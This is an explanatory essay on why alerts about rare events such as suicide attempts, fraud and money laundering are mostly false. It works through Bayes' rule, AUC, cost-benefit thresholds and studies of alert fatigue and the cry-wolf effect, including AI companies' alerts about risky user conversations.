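# Base rates, alert fatigue and how people respond to AI warnings of rare events

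## Why most warnings of rare events are false

An AI monitoring alert is a message that a computer system has flagged a case as risky. Hospitals use these alerts to find patients who may harm themselves, banks use them to detect fraud, and AI companies now send them to reviewers, parents, friends and police when a user's conversations look dangerous. Because these events are rare, most alerts about them are false, even when the system is accurate by the usual measures. Better software only partly solves this problem. People who keep receiving false alerts may respond late or stop responding.

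Suppose a clinician sees an on-screen alert that a patient is at high risk of a suicide attempt. Software triggered the alert because the patient had a high score, based on diagnoses, prescriptions, past visits and questionnaire answers. *Estimates of Workload Associated With Suicide Risk Alerts* (Kline-Simon, Sterling and colleagues, 2020) provides realistic numbers for judging how likely the attempt is. The researchers ran an existing risk model over a year of mental health visits at Kaiser Permanente Northern California, a health system with 4.3 million members, and calculated how many alerts it would have produced.

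Their figures give a value for each of the basic terms. The base rate is the share of all monitored cases in which the event occurs over a stated period. Here, 0.6% of visits were followed by a suicide attempt within 90 days. The threshold is the risk score above which the system sends an alert. Setting it to capture the top 5% of scores would have produced alerts on a median of 162 visits per weekday across the region, compared with 14 for the top 1% and 4 for the top 0.5%. Sensitivity is the share of real events for which the system sends an alert, and it was 41% at the top-5% threshold. The false positive rate is the share of cases without the event for which the system still sends an alert. It equals one minus specificity, which medical papers usually report instead. At the same threshold, it must have been a little under 5%, because nearly all the visits in the top 5% were not followed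 by an attempt.

The clinician wants to know the positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of alerts that precede or correspond to an actual event. At the top-5% threshold, the PPV was 6.4%, so roughly 15 in 16 alerts would have been false alarms, meaning alerts for cases without the event.

### Bayes' rule in whole numbers

Bayes' rule gives the PPV from the other three quantities:

PPV = (base rate × sensitivity) / (base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

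The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts that are true. Suppose a system watches one million people, of whom 1,000 will have the event, a base rate of 0.1%. Its sensitivity is 80%, so it alerts on 800 of the 1,000 real cases. Its false positive rate is 5%, so it also alerts on 49,950 of the other 999,000 people. Only 800 of the 50,750 alerts are true, so the PPV is about 1.6%.

The obvious improvement is to catch every real case. That barely helps, as the middle row of this table shows.

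| Sensitivity | False positive rate | True alerts | False alerts | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 800 | 49,950 | 1.6% |
| 100% | 5% | 1,000 | 49,950 | 2.0% |
| 80% | 0.5% | 800 | 4,995 | 13.8% |

Sensitivity applies only to the 1,000 true cases, while the false positive rate applies to the other 999,000 people. Raising sensitivity by one percentage point therefore adds 10 true alerts, but raising the false positive rate by the same amount adds 9,990 false ones. Even after a tenfold cut in the false positive rate, about six in seven alerts are still false.

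For half its alerts to be true, the system in the example would need a false positive rate of about 0.08% at 80% sensitivity. This can be worked out from the likelihood ratio, which is the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate. The ratio measures how much more often the system flags a case with the event than a case without it. The odds of the event after an alert are the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. In the example, the odds start at 1 to 999 and the likelihood ratio is 16, so the odds after an alert are 16 to 999. Even odds require a likelihood ratio of 999, and 80% divided by 999 is about 0.08%.

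*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026), a study of tools that predict violence by defendants awaiting trial, states the same relation as a general bound. For an alert to be right half the time at a base rate of 1%, it needs a likelihood ratio of 99. *The 'double whammy' of low prevalence in clinical risk prediction* (Fanshawe and Fazel, 2021) gives the same number for medicine and adds that epidemiologists rarely observe ratios that large in any field. More data and more complex models can raise the ratio, but it would have to rise a lot to reach 99.

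Even a near-perfect test gives mostly false warnings when the event is rare enough. Teismann, Janssen and Heering (2026), in *Suicide risk assessment*, quote a calculation for an imaginary suicide screen with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity. In a group where 20% of people die by suicide, its PPV would be 96%. If it were applied to everyone in the United States, where the yearly suicide rate is about 13 per 100,000, its PPV would be 1.3%.

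People find this hard to believe because of the base-rate fallacy, which is judging what an alert means from the system's accuracy while ignoring how rare the event is. A related error is to mistake sensitivity for PPV, assuming that if a test catches 80% of cases, a positive result is 80% certain. Ulrich Hoffrage and Gerd Gigerenzer asked 24 experienced physicians how likely colon cancer was after a positive screening test, and gave them the base rate (0.3%), the sensitivity (50%) and the false positive rate (3%). The correct answer was about 5%. *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* reports that the physicians' answers ranged from 1% to 99%. When another 24 physicians received the same facts as counts of people, 16 answered correctly, which is a good reason to do the calculation in whole numbers.

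Medical training alone does not seem to prevent the base-rate fallacy. Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026), in *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, gave eight diagnostic reasoning problems to 30 physicians and 56 students. Between 65% and 93% of answers were wrong, depending on the problem. On a score that combined correctness with confidence, the physicians did not do significantly better than the students, though senior physicians did better than junior ones. The sample was small and came partly from two local hospitals. The problem also occurs outside medicine. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, recall that Stefan Axelsson made the base-rate argument about software that detects network intrusions.

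### Why a high AUC says little about PPV

Developers of risk models often report a different figure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUC. The curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The AUC is the probability that the system gives a randomly chosen case with the event a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

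That definition does not include the base rate. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, simulated one classifier in two populations. At the same point on the same curve, the PPV was 87% where one case in ten was positive and 39% where one in a hundred was. They consider it a strength that the curve describes the classifier independently of the population, and they are right that rarity does not inflate the AUC. Anyone who knows the base rate can work out the PPV at any point on the curve, but a reader who sees only the AUC cannot, because it gives neither the point nor the base rate.

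The million-person example shows how misleading the area under the ROC curve (AUC) can be. If a system has a single threshold, its ROC curve is two straight lines and the AUC is (1 + sensitivity − false positive rate) / 2. The original system scores 0.875. Raising its sensitivity to 100% increases the AUC to 0.975, with a PPV of 2.0%. Cutting its false positive rate tenfold instead increases the AUC only to about 0.90, but with a PPV of 13.8%. Someone choosing by AUC would pick the system whose alerts are about one-seventh as likely to be true. For a rare event, the part of the curve that matters is almost entirely the far left edge, where false positives are very few, and that edge contributes little to the total area. Richardson and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the area over that region alone when performance on the rare cases matters most.

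Real models show the same pattern. Haroz, Rebman and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of Machine Learning Suicide Risk Models in an American Indian Population*, tested one model for suicide attempts and another for suicide deaths. The model for deaths had the higher AUC, 0.86 against 0.81. Yet at thresholds that caught half the events within 90 days, staff would have had to evaluate 1,440 flagged visits for each one followed by a death, and 61 for each one followed by an attempt. (The patients included only 37 who died by suicide, so the 1,440 is very uncertain.)

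Recalibrating a model by rescaling its scores can make the percentage printed on an alert accurate, but it cannot make a larger share of the alerts true at the same sensitivity. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) gives the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is cancerous. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would make every woman appear safe but leave the AUC unchanged, because the AUC depends only on their order. Pollanen proves that any rescaling that keeps the order of the scores also keeps the likelihood ratio of an alert at the matching threshold.

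### The event and the time window

A PPV is only meaningful for a defined event and time window, because both affect the base rate. An alert might mean that a person is having suicidal thoughts today, or that the person will die by suicide within 30 days. The same words in a record could trigger either alert. Suicidal thoughts are far more common than suicide deaths, so the two readings have very different PPVs. A clinician can also check for suicidal thoughts by asking.

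Walsh, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *Prospective Validation of an Electronic Health Record–Based, Real-Time Suicide Risk Model*, used the same score and 30-day window for two events. In the highest-risk group, they found one case of recorded suicidal thoughts for every 23 predictions and one suicide attempt for every 271. Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, calculated the PPV over one year of a hypothetical model that is equally strong in every case, with a likelihood ratio of 10. Its PPV would be 0.1% for suicide in the general population. Among people discharged after hospital treatment for self-harm, it would be 17% for suicide and 66% for further self-harm.

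Shortening the period an alert covers makes it more likely to be false. A patient who will die in three months is still alive next week, so an alert about next week is false. Teismann and colleagues modelled this for patients who had just left psychiatric hospital, and estimated 77 false alarms per correct prediction over a year, about 220 over a month and about 4,600 over a single day. The exact ratios are illustrative, because they hold sensitivity and specificity fixed and take both from studies that followed patients for more than five years on average. A model built to detect signs of immediate danger might do better. But for any fixed set of alerts, a shorter period can only reduce the number that are correct.

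Predicting a more common event raises the PPV, but only by asking an easier question. In the million-person example, a tenfold rise in the base rate improves the PPV about as much as the tenfold cut in false positives did. Fanshawe and Fazel discuss this approach for suicide, with self-harm or suicidal thoughts as the predicted event. They point out that most people with suicidal thoughts do not die by suicide, and that clinicians may not change what they do for an outcome they consider less meaningful.

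### False alerts, useless alerts and alert fatigue

An alert can be correct and still be useless. An alarm can correctly report a patient's low oxygen but need no response because the level recovers by itself within seconds. A suicide-risk alert can be correct but give the psychiatrist no new information. A non-actionable alert calls for no response, either because it is false or because it is true but unimportant. Klopfenstein, Flint and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets*, take the distinction between actionable and non-actionable alarms from the international standard for medical alarms, under which an alarm is actionable if staff should intervene within a set time to prevent or counteract a patient's deterioration. They note that much alarm research has sorted alarms only into true and false. Usage also varies, so percentages from different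 studies may not measure the same thing. *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* uses "nonactionable" only for correct alarms, while *Patient Monitoring Alarms in an Intensive Care Unit* includes false ones.

Alert fatigue means that people respond to alerts more slowly, more weakly or not at all because they have received many that need no action. The definition is not settled. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* (Michels, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 32 publications and found that a significant portion did not fully define the term. For security teams, Ndichu and colleagues count fatigue as present when any one of three measures passes a local limit: the share of alerts that nobody investigates, the loss of accuracy over a shift, or the false positive rate. Including the false positive rate seems a mistake because it builds a suspected cause into the definition,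 so a team whose rate passed the limit would count as fatigued even if it answered every alert promptly.

Recipients might stop responding because they get too many alerts, because too many of the alerts are false, or because they have too much other work. The remedy depends on the cause. Extra staff would relieve an overworked clinic but would not make anyone trust a system that is nearly always wrong. The number of alerts and the share that are false tend to rise and fall together. For example, the tenfold cut in false positives above also reduces the total from 50,750 alerts to 5,795. If staff then answered faster, nobody could tell whether they did so because there were fewer alerts or because more of them were true.

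In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tried to separate the causes of alert fatigue using the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York, who had received nearly 1.3 million reminders about recommended care. For each additional reminder per visit, a clinician was 30% less likely to accept a given reminder. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. The number of patients and visits a clinician handled had no detectable effect on acceptance.

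This is tentative evidence that the alerts themselves matter more than the surrounding work. The study was an observational comparison of clinicians, and it used repeated alerts as a proxy for uninformative ones, though many of the repeats may have been true. A yearly count of visits is also a poor measure of how rushed someone was when a reminder appeared. Hospital staff in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* did name time pressure as a cause, along with information overload and alerts irrelevant to their role.

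Stronger evidence on how people respond to warnings comes from laboratory experiments that control the false alarm rate, and from weather warnings, hospital alarms, and fraud and security alerts in everyday use. Studies of suicide-risk prediction cover both its accuracy and what happened to patients after clinicians received alerts. The newest source of evidence is the alerts that AI companies now send.

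## How to choose the threshold for an alert

An alert with a PPV of 1.6% can be useful, depending on what the recipient does with it. Phoning about 60 people to reach one who is in danger may be sensible, but sending police to 60 homes probably isn't. Decision theory turns this intuition into a rule for setting the threshold.

### Weighing false alarms against true alerts

Let p be the probability that the event is real in a case with a given score. Acting on a false alarm has a cost, C. Acting on a true alert has a net benefit, B, compared with doing nothing. On average, acting gains p × B and loses (1 − p) × C, so it pays when the first amount is larger than the second. Rearranging gives the threshold:

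p > C / (C + B)

Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, trace the medical version of this rule to the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer. The threshold depends only on the ratio of B to C. If the benefit of acting on a true alert is nine times the harm of acting on a false one, the threshold is 10%. If the benefit is 99 times the harm, the threshold is 1%.

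The harm from a false positive and the benefit of a correct alert need to be in the same unit. A worked example from the US National Academies uses years of life. Finding a slow-growing cancer early adds 0.5 years, and a false positive shortens life by 0.05 years on average because of the risks that follow it. The threshold is therefore 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.5), or about 9%.

By the same arithmetic, a PPV of 1% can be high enough to justify a phone call but too low to justify a police visit. Suppose, for illustration, that reaching a person in danger does 500 units of good and a needless phone call does 1 unit of harm. A needless police visit does 50 units of harm, because it frightens the household, occupies officers and occasionally ends in violence. Of 100 alerts, only 1 is true. Phoning all 100 people does 500 units of good and 99 of harm. Sending police to all 100 does the same good but 4,950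 units of harm. The PPV must be above about 0.2% to justify the call and about 9% to justify the visit.

Police can do things that a caller can't, so a warranted visit might do more good than a warranted call. But even if it did five times as much good, the visits would still do more harm than good overall at this PPV. With the original benefit of 500, the harm and good would balance only if a needless visit did about 5 units of harm, which seems implausibly low for an unexpected police visit to someone in distress.

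Many alerts warn of events that have not happened yet, and the response prevents only some of them. Everyone who receives the response bears its harm, including the people it helps. Djulbegovic and colleagues show that the threshold in such cases is the harm of the response divided by the share of events it prevents. If the response prevents nothing, an alert can't be justified at any PPV. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, give the example of a drug that prevents 10% of heart attacks and causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of patients. The drug is worth giving only to people whose risk of a heart attack is above 10%. If it prevented 20% of heart attacks, the threshold would be 5%.

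Mathematics can't supply the values of C and B. CREATE's *Scurich SDT project Final Report* (2022), a University of Southern California study of aviation security, treats the acceptable balance between false alarms and misses as a subjective value judgement. Once people have made that judgement, they should calculate the threshold from it instead of adjusting the threshold by feel. In *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions* (2010), Botzer, Meyer and colleagues asked 72 engineering students to set the threshold of a simulated fault detector. The students knew how common faults were and what each kind of error cost. The best threshold was 1.7 higher on a logarithmic scale when false alarms were the more expensive error than when misses were, but the students' thresholds differed by less than 0.5. Students who could see the PPV at each setting adjusted well to how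 common faults were, but even they barely reacted to the costs.

### The threshold as a likelihood ratio

The rule can also show how strong the evidence in a single case must be. Acting pays when the odds of the event are greater than C/B. Those odds are the odds before the alert multiplied by the likelihood ratio, so the condition becomes:

likelihood ratio > ((1 − base rate) / base rate) × (C / B)

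*Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) credits this formula to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, who derived it in 1954 for signal detection theory, the study of how to tell a signal, such as a radar echo, from noise. In the million-person example, where the odds against the event are 999 to 1, the phone call needs a likelihood ratio of about 2 and the police visit one of about 100. In a clinic where 1% of patients will have the event, the police visit would need a ratio of only about 10. A threshold that suits a clinic is therefore far too low for the general public, even if the software is equally good in both places.

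This likelihood ratio applies to cases exactly at the threshold, whereas sensitivity divided by the false positive rate is an average over all the cases above it, including the obvious ones. Swets and colleagues show how much the two can differ with illustrative figures for breast cancer. A strict threshold catches 80% of cancers and wrongly flags 20% of healthy women, while a more lenient one catches 95% and wrongly flags 50%. The lenient threshold's alerts have an overall likelihood ratio of 1.9. But the alerts it adds cover 15% of the women with cancer and 30% of those without, a ratio of 0.5, so the odds that one of these additional women has cancer are half those of the average woman screened.

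An alert system can have an acceptable overall PPV and still send many alerts that aren't worth acting on. The share of true alerts among those with scores just above the threshold is the figure to compare with C / (C + B).

### Net benefit and decision curves

Decision curve analysis uses the same trade-off to judge a whole system. Vickers and colleagues define a system's net benefit as:

net benefit = sensitivity × base rate − false positive rate × (1 − base rate) × w

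Here w = C/B is the odds at the threshold probability. A doctor who would perform up to ten biopsies to find one dangerous cancer has a threshold of 10%. The odds are 1 to 9, so each needless biopsy cancels one-ninth of the benefit of finding a dangerous cancer.

Their example is a test for men who may need a prostate biopsy. Of every 1,000 men, 100 have high-grade cancer. The test has a sensitivity of 40% and a specificity of 90%, so it correctly flags 40 men and wrongly flags 90. The table gives the net benefit per 1,000 men, counted in cancers found. The net benefit of doing no biopsies is always zero.

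| Threshold | Needless biopsies equal to one cancer found | Biopsy everyone | Biopsy men who test positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 52.6 | 35.3 |
| 10% | 9 | 0 | 30.0 |
| 20% | 4 | −125.0 | 17.5 |

A doctor who is very worried about missing a cancer should ignore this test and biopsy everyone. For a doctor whose threshold for a biopsy is a 10% or 20% risk of cancer, using the test is better than biopsying everyone or no one. A decision curve plots these results over a range of thresholds, so readers who disagree about how bad a missed cancer is compared with an unnecessary biopsy can each look up the result at their own threshold. Where people can agree on a plausible range of thresholds, *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* (2025) supports evaluating systems over that range alone.

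In the million-person example, the original system has a net benefit equivalent to about 700 true alerts if the response is the phone call. If the response is the police visit, the net benefit is about −4,200, much worse than having no system. Cutting the false positive rate tenfold raises the net benefit of the police visits to about +300.

### Suicide prediction in primary care

*Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients* (Ross, Zuromski and colleagues, 2021) applies this reasoning to suicide prediction using realistic costs. It simulates a population of US adults who have a primary care doctor. In the simulation, a clinician assesses every flagged patient in person, at a cost of $76, and then offers either a safety plan with follow-up phone calls or a more expensive course of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT). The researchers counted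 a programme as cost-effective if it cost the health system no more than $150,000 per quality-adjusted life-year (a year of life in full health).

| | Safety plan and calls | CBT |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in suicide attempts | 17% | 53% |
| Yearly health care cost per patient | $96 | $1,088 |
| Sensitivity needed at 95% specificity | 17.0% | 35.7% |
| PPV needed for suicide attempts | 0.8% | 1.7% |
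| PPV needed for suicide deaths | 0.07% | 0.2% |

These thresholds are low because a suicide attempt is so harmful and the interventions are fairly cheap. At a PPV of 0.8%, clinicians would have to assess and phone about 750 people to prevent one attempt, at a total cost of roughly $130,000 before any savings. CBT costs eleven times as much as the calls but needs only about twice the PPV, because it prevents three times as many attempts and both programmes include the cost of the same initial assessment. Ross and colleagues point out that doctors already act on similar risks elsewhere. For example, US guidelines recommend anticoagulants for patients with an irregular heartbeat once their yearly stroke risk passes 0.6% to 2%.

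When the researchers halved or doubled the population's suicide risk, the required PPV for the calls stayed at about 0.8%, as expected from the decision rule, since C / (C + B) does not contain the base rate. The sensitivity needed to reach that PPV fell from 34% in the low-risk population to 8% in the high-risk one. The required PPV depended much more on how well the intervention worked. Halving the intervention's effect doubled the required PPV, to 1.6% for the calls and 3.4% for CBT.

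The estimates of how well the interventions work are also the weakest part of the evidence. They come mostly from people who sought help at an emergency department, often after an attempt. When Ross and colleagues published their model, nobody had tested the interventions on outpatients whom software had flagged. Even without that problem, the uncertainty is large. The 95% interval for the required sensitivity runs from 7% to 37% for the calls and from 23% to 60% for CBT. The researchers concluded that several existing models were accurate enough for pilot programmes, but that large-scale use would be premature.

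*Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* describes a similar analysis for England, which evaluated the economics of OxMIS, a tool that estimates suicide risk in people with severe mental illness. Offering more intensive care to patients whose estimated risk was above 1% saved money and slightly improved health.

Ross and colleagues assume that clinicians assess every patient the system flags. They allow for patients who decline help, but not for clinicians who are too busy to follow up alerts or have stopped paying attention to them.

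### Limited capacity

If a clinic can assess only 14 patients a day, its threshold is whatever score produces 14 alerts a day. In the Kaiser Permanente study, that was the top 1% of scores. This sets the threshold as a percentile, without directly weighing the drawbacks and benefits of an alert. REACH VET, the US Veterans Health Administration's suicide prevention programme, also uses a percentile. It treats patients with the top 0.1% of risk scores as high-risk, according to *Retraining the veterans health administration's REACH VET suicide risk prediction model*. Such a small group can account for only a small part of the total risk. *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET suicide prediction* (2025) reports that the programme's model missed 98.1% of suicide deaths.

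A percentile keeps the workload steady, but the number of alerts doesn't change with the overall level of risk. If every patient's risk doubled, the clinic would still receive 14 alerts a day. Managers can check the percentile by comparing the risk of the lowest-ranked patient on the list with the cost-benefit threshold, C / (C + B). If that patient's risk is well above the threshold, the clinic is turning away people it should help, and hiring more staff would probably be worthwhile. If it is below the threshold, the clinic should leave some of its places empty.

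When capacity is fixed, a more accurate model can't reduce the workload, but it can help staff reach more of the people who need attention. *A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support* compares two models that predict which patients will return to hospital, with AUCs of 0.85 and 0.73. Staff saw roughly the same number of patients with either model, but with the more accurate one they anticipated many more of the returns and saved significantly more money.

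### A second check before acting

A recipient can also look for more information before deciding. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer derived two thresholds for doctors who can order a further test. The doctor should do nothing if the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, order the test if it is between the two, and treat the patient without delay if it is above the upper one. A monitoring system can work in the same way, with a low threshold for sending a case to a reviewer and a much higher one for contacting anyone else.

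In the million-person example, the odds that an alert is true are 800 to 49,950. If a second test with a likelihood ratio of 20 is also positive, the odds rise to 16,000 to 49,950, a PPV of about 24%. That is above the 9% needed for the police visit in the earlier illustration.

The second test also misses some real cases. For example, a test with a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 4% has a likelihood ratio of 20. It would pass on 640 of the 800 true alerts and 1,998 of the false ones, so the sensitivity of the whole process would fall from 80% to 64%. Someone would also have to carry out the test 50,750 times. At five minutes each, this would take more than 4,200 hours, nearly all of which would go to false alarms. The final recipients would get far fewer false alerts, but the reviewers would still be checking alerts with a PPV of 1.6% and may develop alert fatigue themselves.

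The calculation assumes that the two tests make errors independently. Among people without the event, those who trigger the first alert must be no more likely than others to test positive on the second test, and the same must be true among people with the event. This is often not the case. If the first system misclassifies a song lyric as a suicide threat, a second system that analyses the same message may do so too. Swets and colleagues warn that counting the same information twice distorts the estimated probability. If the second test wrongly confirmed 20% of the first system's false alarms instead of 4%, its likelihood ratio would fall to 4 and the final PPV to about 6%. A second check should therefore use different evidence where possible, such as a conversation with the person.

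### When the response depends on the threshold

The calculations so far assume that recipients act on every alert. If they act on only some, the share of events they act on is the sensitivity multiplied by the response rate. Suppose a system has a sensitivity of 80% but sends so many false alarms that recipients act on only 30% of alerts. They then act on 24% of events. If a higher threshold cuts the sensitivity to 50% but raises the response rate to 80%, they act on 40% of events, even though the system detects fewer of them.

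This example assumes that recipients ignore true and false alerts equally often. A nurse who knows the patient may be able to tell some true alerts from false ones, and a low response rate then does less harm. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* cites 1985 work by Sorkin and Woods showing that a person with an automatic alarm may do better than a person alone only when the false alarm rate is fairly low.

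If a lower PPV makes people respond less, C / (C + B) is too low a threshold, because it includes the cost of acting on each additional false alarm but not the alarm's effect on how people treat other alerts. The hospital or company that sends the alerts may have little reason to care about this effect, especially if it gets the blame for missed events and someone else deals with the false alarms.

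*A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) presents an economic model of this problem. In the model, a bank monitors a transaction and receives a signal that makes money laundering look more or less likely. The bank can't pass this signal on to the government, which sees only whether the bank filed a report and uses that to decide how hard to investigate. The bank pays a fine if investigators prove laundering that it did not report, but if it reports an innocent customer, it pays only the cost of filing the report.

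A large enough fine for unreported laundering can lead a bank to report every transaction. Suppose that 1% of transactions are laundering and that the bank's signal is right 90% of the time for both laundering and legitimate transactions. If the bank reports only the transactions that look suspicious, its reports have a PPV of 8.3%. Of the transactions that don't look suspicious, 0.11% are laundering. Suppose also that filing a report costs $50 and that investigators catch one in ten launderers whom the bank didn't report. Once the fine is above about $450,000, reporting an unsuspicious transaction costs the bank less than the expected fine. The bank then reports everything, so the PPV falls to the base rate of 1% and the reports no longer help the government identify laundering.

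As fines rise in Takáts's model, the number of successful prosecutions first increases and then falls back to where it would be if the bank reported nothing. He therefore recommends moderate fines, together with a fee for each report so that banks bear some of the cost of false alarms. He also argues that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful, because the government will investigate more serious crimes harder anyway, which already increases a bank's chance of being caught. An AI company would have a similar incentive to report too much if it could be sued for failing to report a dangerous user but not for reporting harmless ones.

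Takáts notes that US banks filed many more reports as fines rose, while prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined. This fits the model, but many other things could have caused the decline. By contrast, *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) found that Italian banks filed more reports after inspections by the authorities, and that the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. Pressure to report can apparently lead banks to monitor more closely as well as to report on weaker grounds. Takáts's model allows for this too, since the bank in it would not monitor without at least moderate fines.

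It is also uncertain how much recipients' responses depend on PPV. In experiments, people generally respond less as more alerts turn out to be false, but the size of the effect varies. In the first experiment by Botzer and colleagues, participants followed the detector's signals 90% to 95% of the time on average, although they trusted its fault warnings somewhat less when faults were rare. They had no other information about the product and nothing else to do, so following the signal was their best option, whereas a busy nurse has other tasks and can check the patient directly.

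The case for the higher threshold in the example depends entirely on this effect. If recipients acted on 80% of alerts at both thresholds, they would act on 64% of events at the lower threshold and only 40% at the higher one. The lower threshold leads to action on more events whenever recipients act on more than half of its alerts. An organisation can check this by recording the response rate at each setting before it chooses one.

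## What false alarms do to later responses

False alarms can make people respond less to later alerts, which is known as the cry-wolf effect. An organisation that raises its alert threshold to win back recipients' attention is assuming that this effect is large. Laboratory studies often find a large effect, especially when people are busy or can't check an alarm for themselves. Evidence from outside the laboratory is much less consistent, and studies of tornado warnings have produced conflicting results.

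### Experiments on crying wolf

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz described his early experiments in *Cry Wolf* (1984). He threatened volunteers with an electric shock and gave them three successive warnings over three minutes. In some versions they could protect themselves at any time before the shock, and most of those who did acted as soon as the first warning began. When he cancelled a shock, people reacted with less fear to the next threat. He called this loss of credibility the false alarm effect.

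In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students answered roughly the same share of alarms as were true, a pattern called probability matching. The rest answered all the alarms or none.

Probability matching is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. Suppose 75% of alarms are true and both kinds of mistake are equally harmful. Answering every alarm is right 75% of the time, while probability matching, which means answering a random 75% of them, is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

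For a rare event, the consequences could be much worse. If recipients responded to only 1.6% of alerts, matching the PPV in the million-person example, they would act on about 13 of the 1,000 real events, even though the system detects 800. This estimate extrapolates far from the 25% that Bliss and colleagues tested, and people may not match the PPV so closely when it is this low.

In the first of four experiments in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014), 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant, ordering chemicals while an alarm system flagged containers of faulty product. The system always caught 80% of the faults and wrongly flagged 40% of the good containers. Only the frequency of faults varied, so the PPV ranged from 10% to 90%. After some practice, students answered about 16% of alarms when the PPV was 10% and nearly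 all of them when it was 70% or more. Differences in PPV accounted for roughly half the variation in response rates (a partial eta squared of 0.54).

These averages look like probability matching, but they combine students who responded very differently. Of the 35 students whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of the alarms, another 16 answered some, and 3 answered nearly all. When most alarms were false, ignoring them all was the sensible choice. The students had no other information about the containers and lost the same number of points for ignoring a true alarm as for answering a false one, so ignoring every alarm gave them the most correct decisions and more time for their other task. A cry-wolf effect therefore isn't necessarily an error from the recipient's point of view, but it becomes one when a missed event is much worse than a wasted response.

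### Checking an alarm before acting

In the other three experiments, students could look at the underlying data before deciding what to do. The table shows the results when only 10% of alarms were true.

| Experiment | Students in all | Checking an alarm | Response at a PPV of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | Impossible | Answered about 16% of alarms |
| 2 | 80 | Took about 8 seconds | Checked most alarms; nobody ignored more than 90% |
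| 3 | 60 | Took about 14 seconds | Checked most alarms; 1 student in 12 ignored more than 80% |
| 4 | 60 | As in experiment 2, with an extra task to do | Ignored most alarms; 3 students in 12 ignored more than 90% |

The cry-wolf effect nearly disappeared when students could check whether an alarm was true, and almost doubling the time a check took made little difference. Giving students more to do brought the effect back at the lowest positive predictive value (PPV). Even with the extra work, students whose alarms were true 30% of the time checked them more often than they ignored them or obeyed them without checking.

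Checking took time. In the second experiment, students whose alerts had a PPV of 50% or less completed about 61 chemical orders, compared with about 75 in the first. Conscientious recipients can therefore hide the harm done by a bad alert system, because they keep responding while their other work suffers.

All of this evidence comes from students in sessions of under an hour. Faults were also far more common than most of the events that suicide and fraud models are used to predict, with about 5% of containers faulty even at a PPV of 10%. I expect the pressure to stop checking to be greater over months of work at a PPV of 1% or 2%, but these experiments can't show that.

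Professionals who can see the raw data may also resist the effect. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, studied controllers who receive an alert when two aircraft seem to be on converging paths. They found no evidence that controllers at centres with more false alerts neglected true alerts or responded to them more slowly. Controllers can see the aircraft on radar and have often noticed the conflict before the alert.

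False alarms can also make people slower to respond when they do respond. According to Manzey and colleagues, *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995) found that responses were mostly quick at PPVs of 39% and above, but clearly shifted to slow at 25%. Results from experiments with drivers are less consistent. In *False Alarm Effects in Early Warnings for Emergency Vehicles*, drivers who had received a false alert moved over more slowly for a later emergency vehicle, but two false alerts slowed them no more than one did. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* found that participants ignored the warning sounds whether or not they were reliable, and cites several simulator studies in which the false alarm rate made little difference to compliance.

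### Compliance and reliance

An alert system also affects what people do while it is silent. Joachim Meyer, who studies how people use automation, distinguished compliance, which is acting when the system alerts, from reliance, which is not checking for oneself while it is silent. In theory, compliance should depend on how often alerts are true, and reliance on how often a real event is happening when the system is silent.

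These two figures differ greatly for rare events. In the million-person example, an alert is right 1.6% of the time. Of the 949,250 people without an alert, only 200 will have the event, so silence is right 99.98% of the time. Someone who learned only from experience would ignore the alerts, trust the silence and miss nearly every case.

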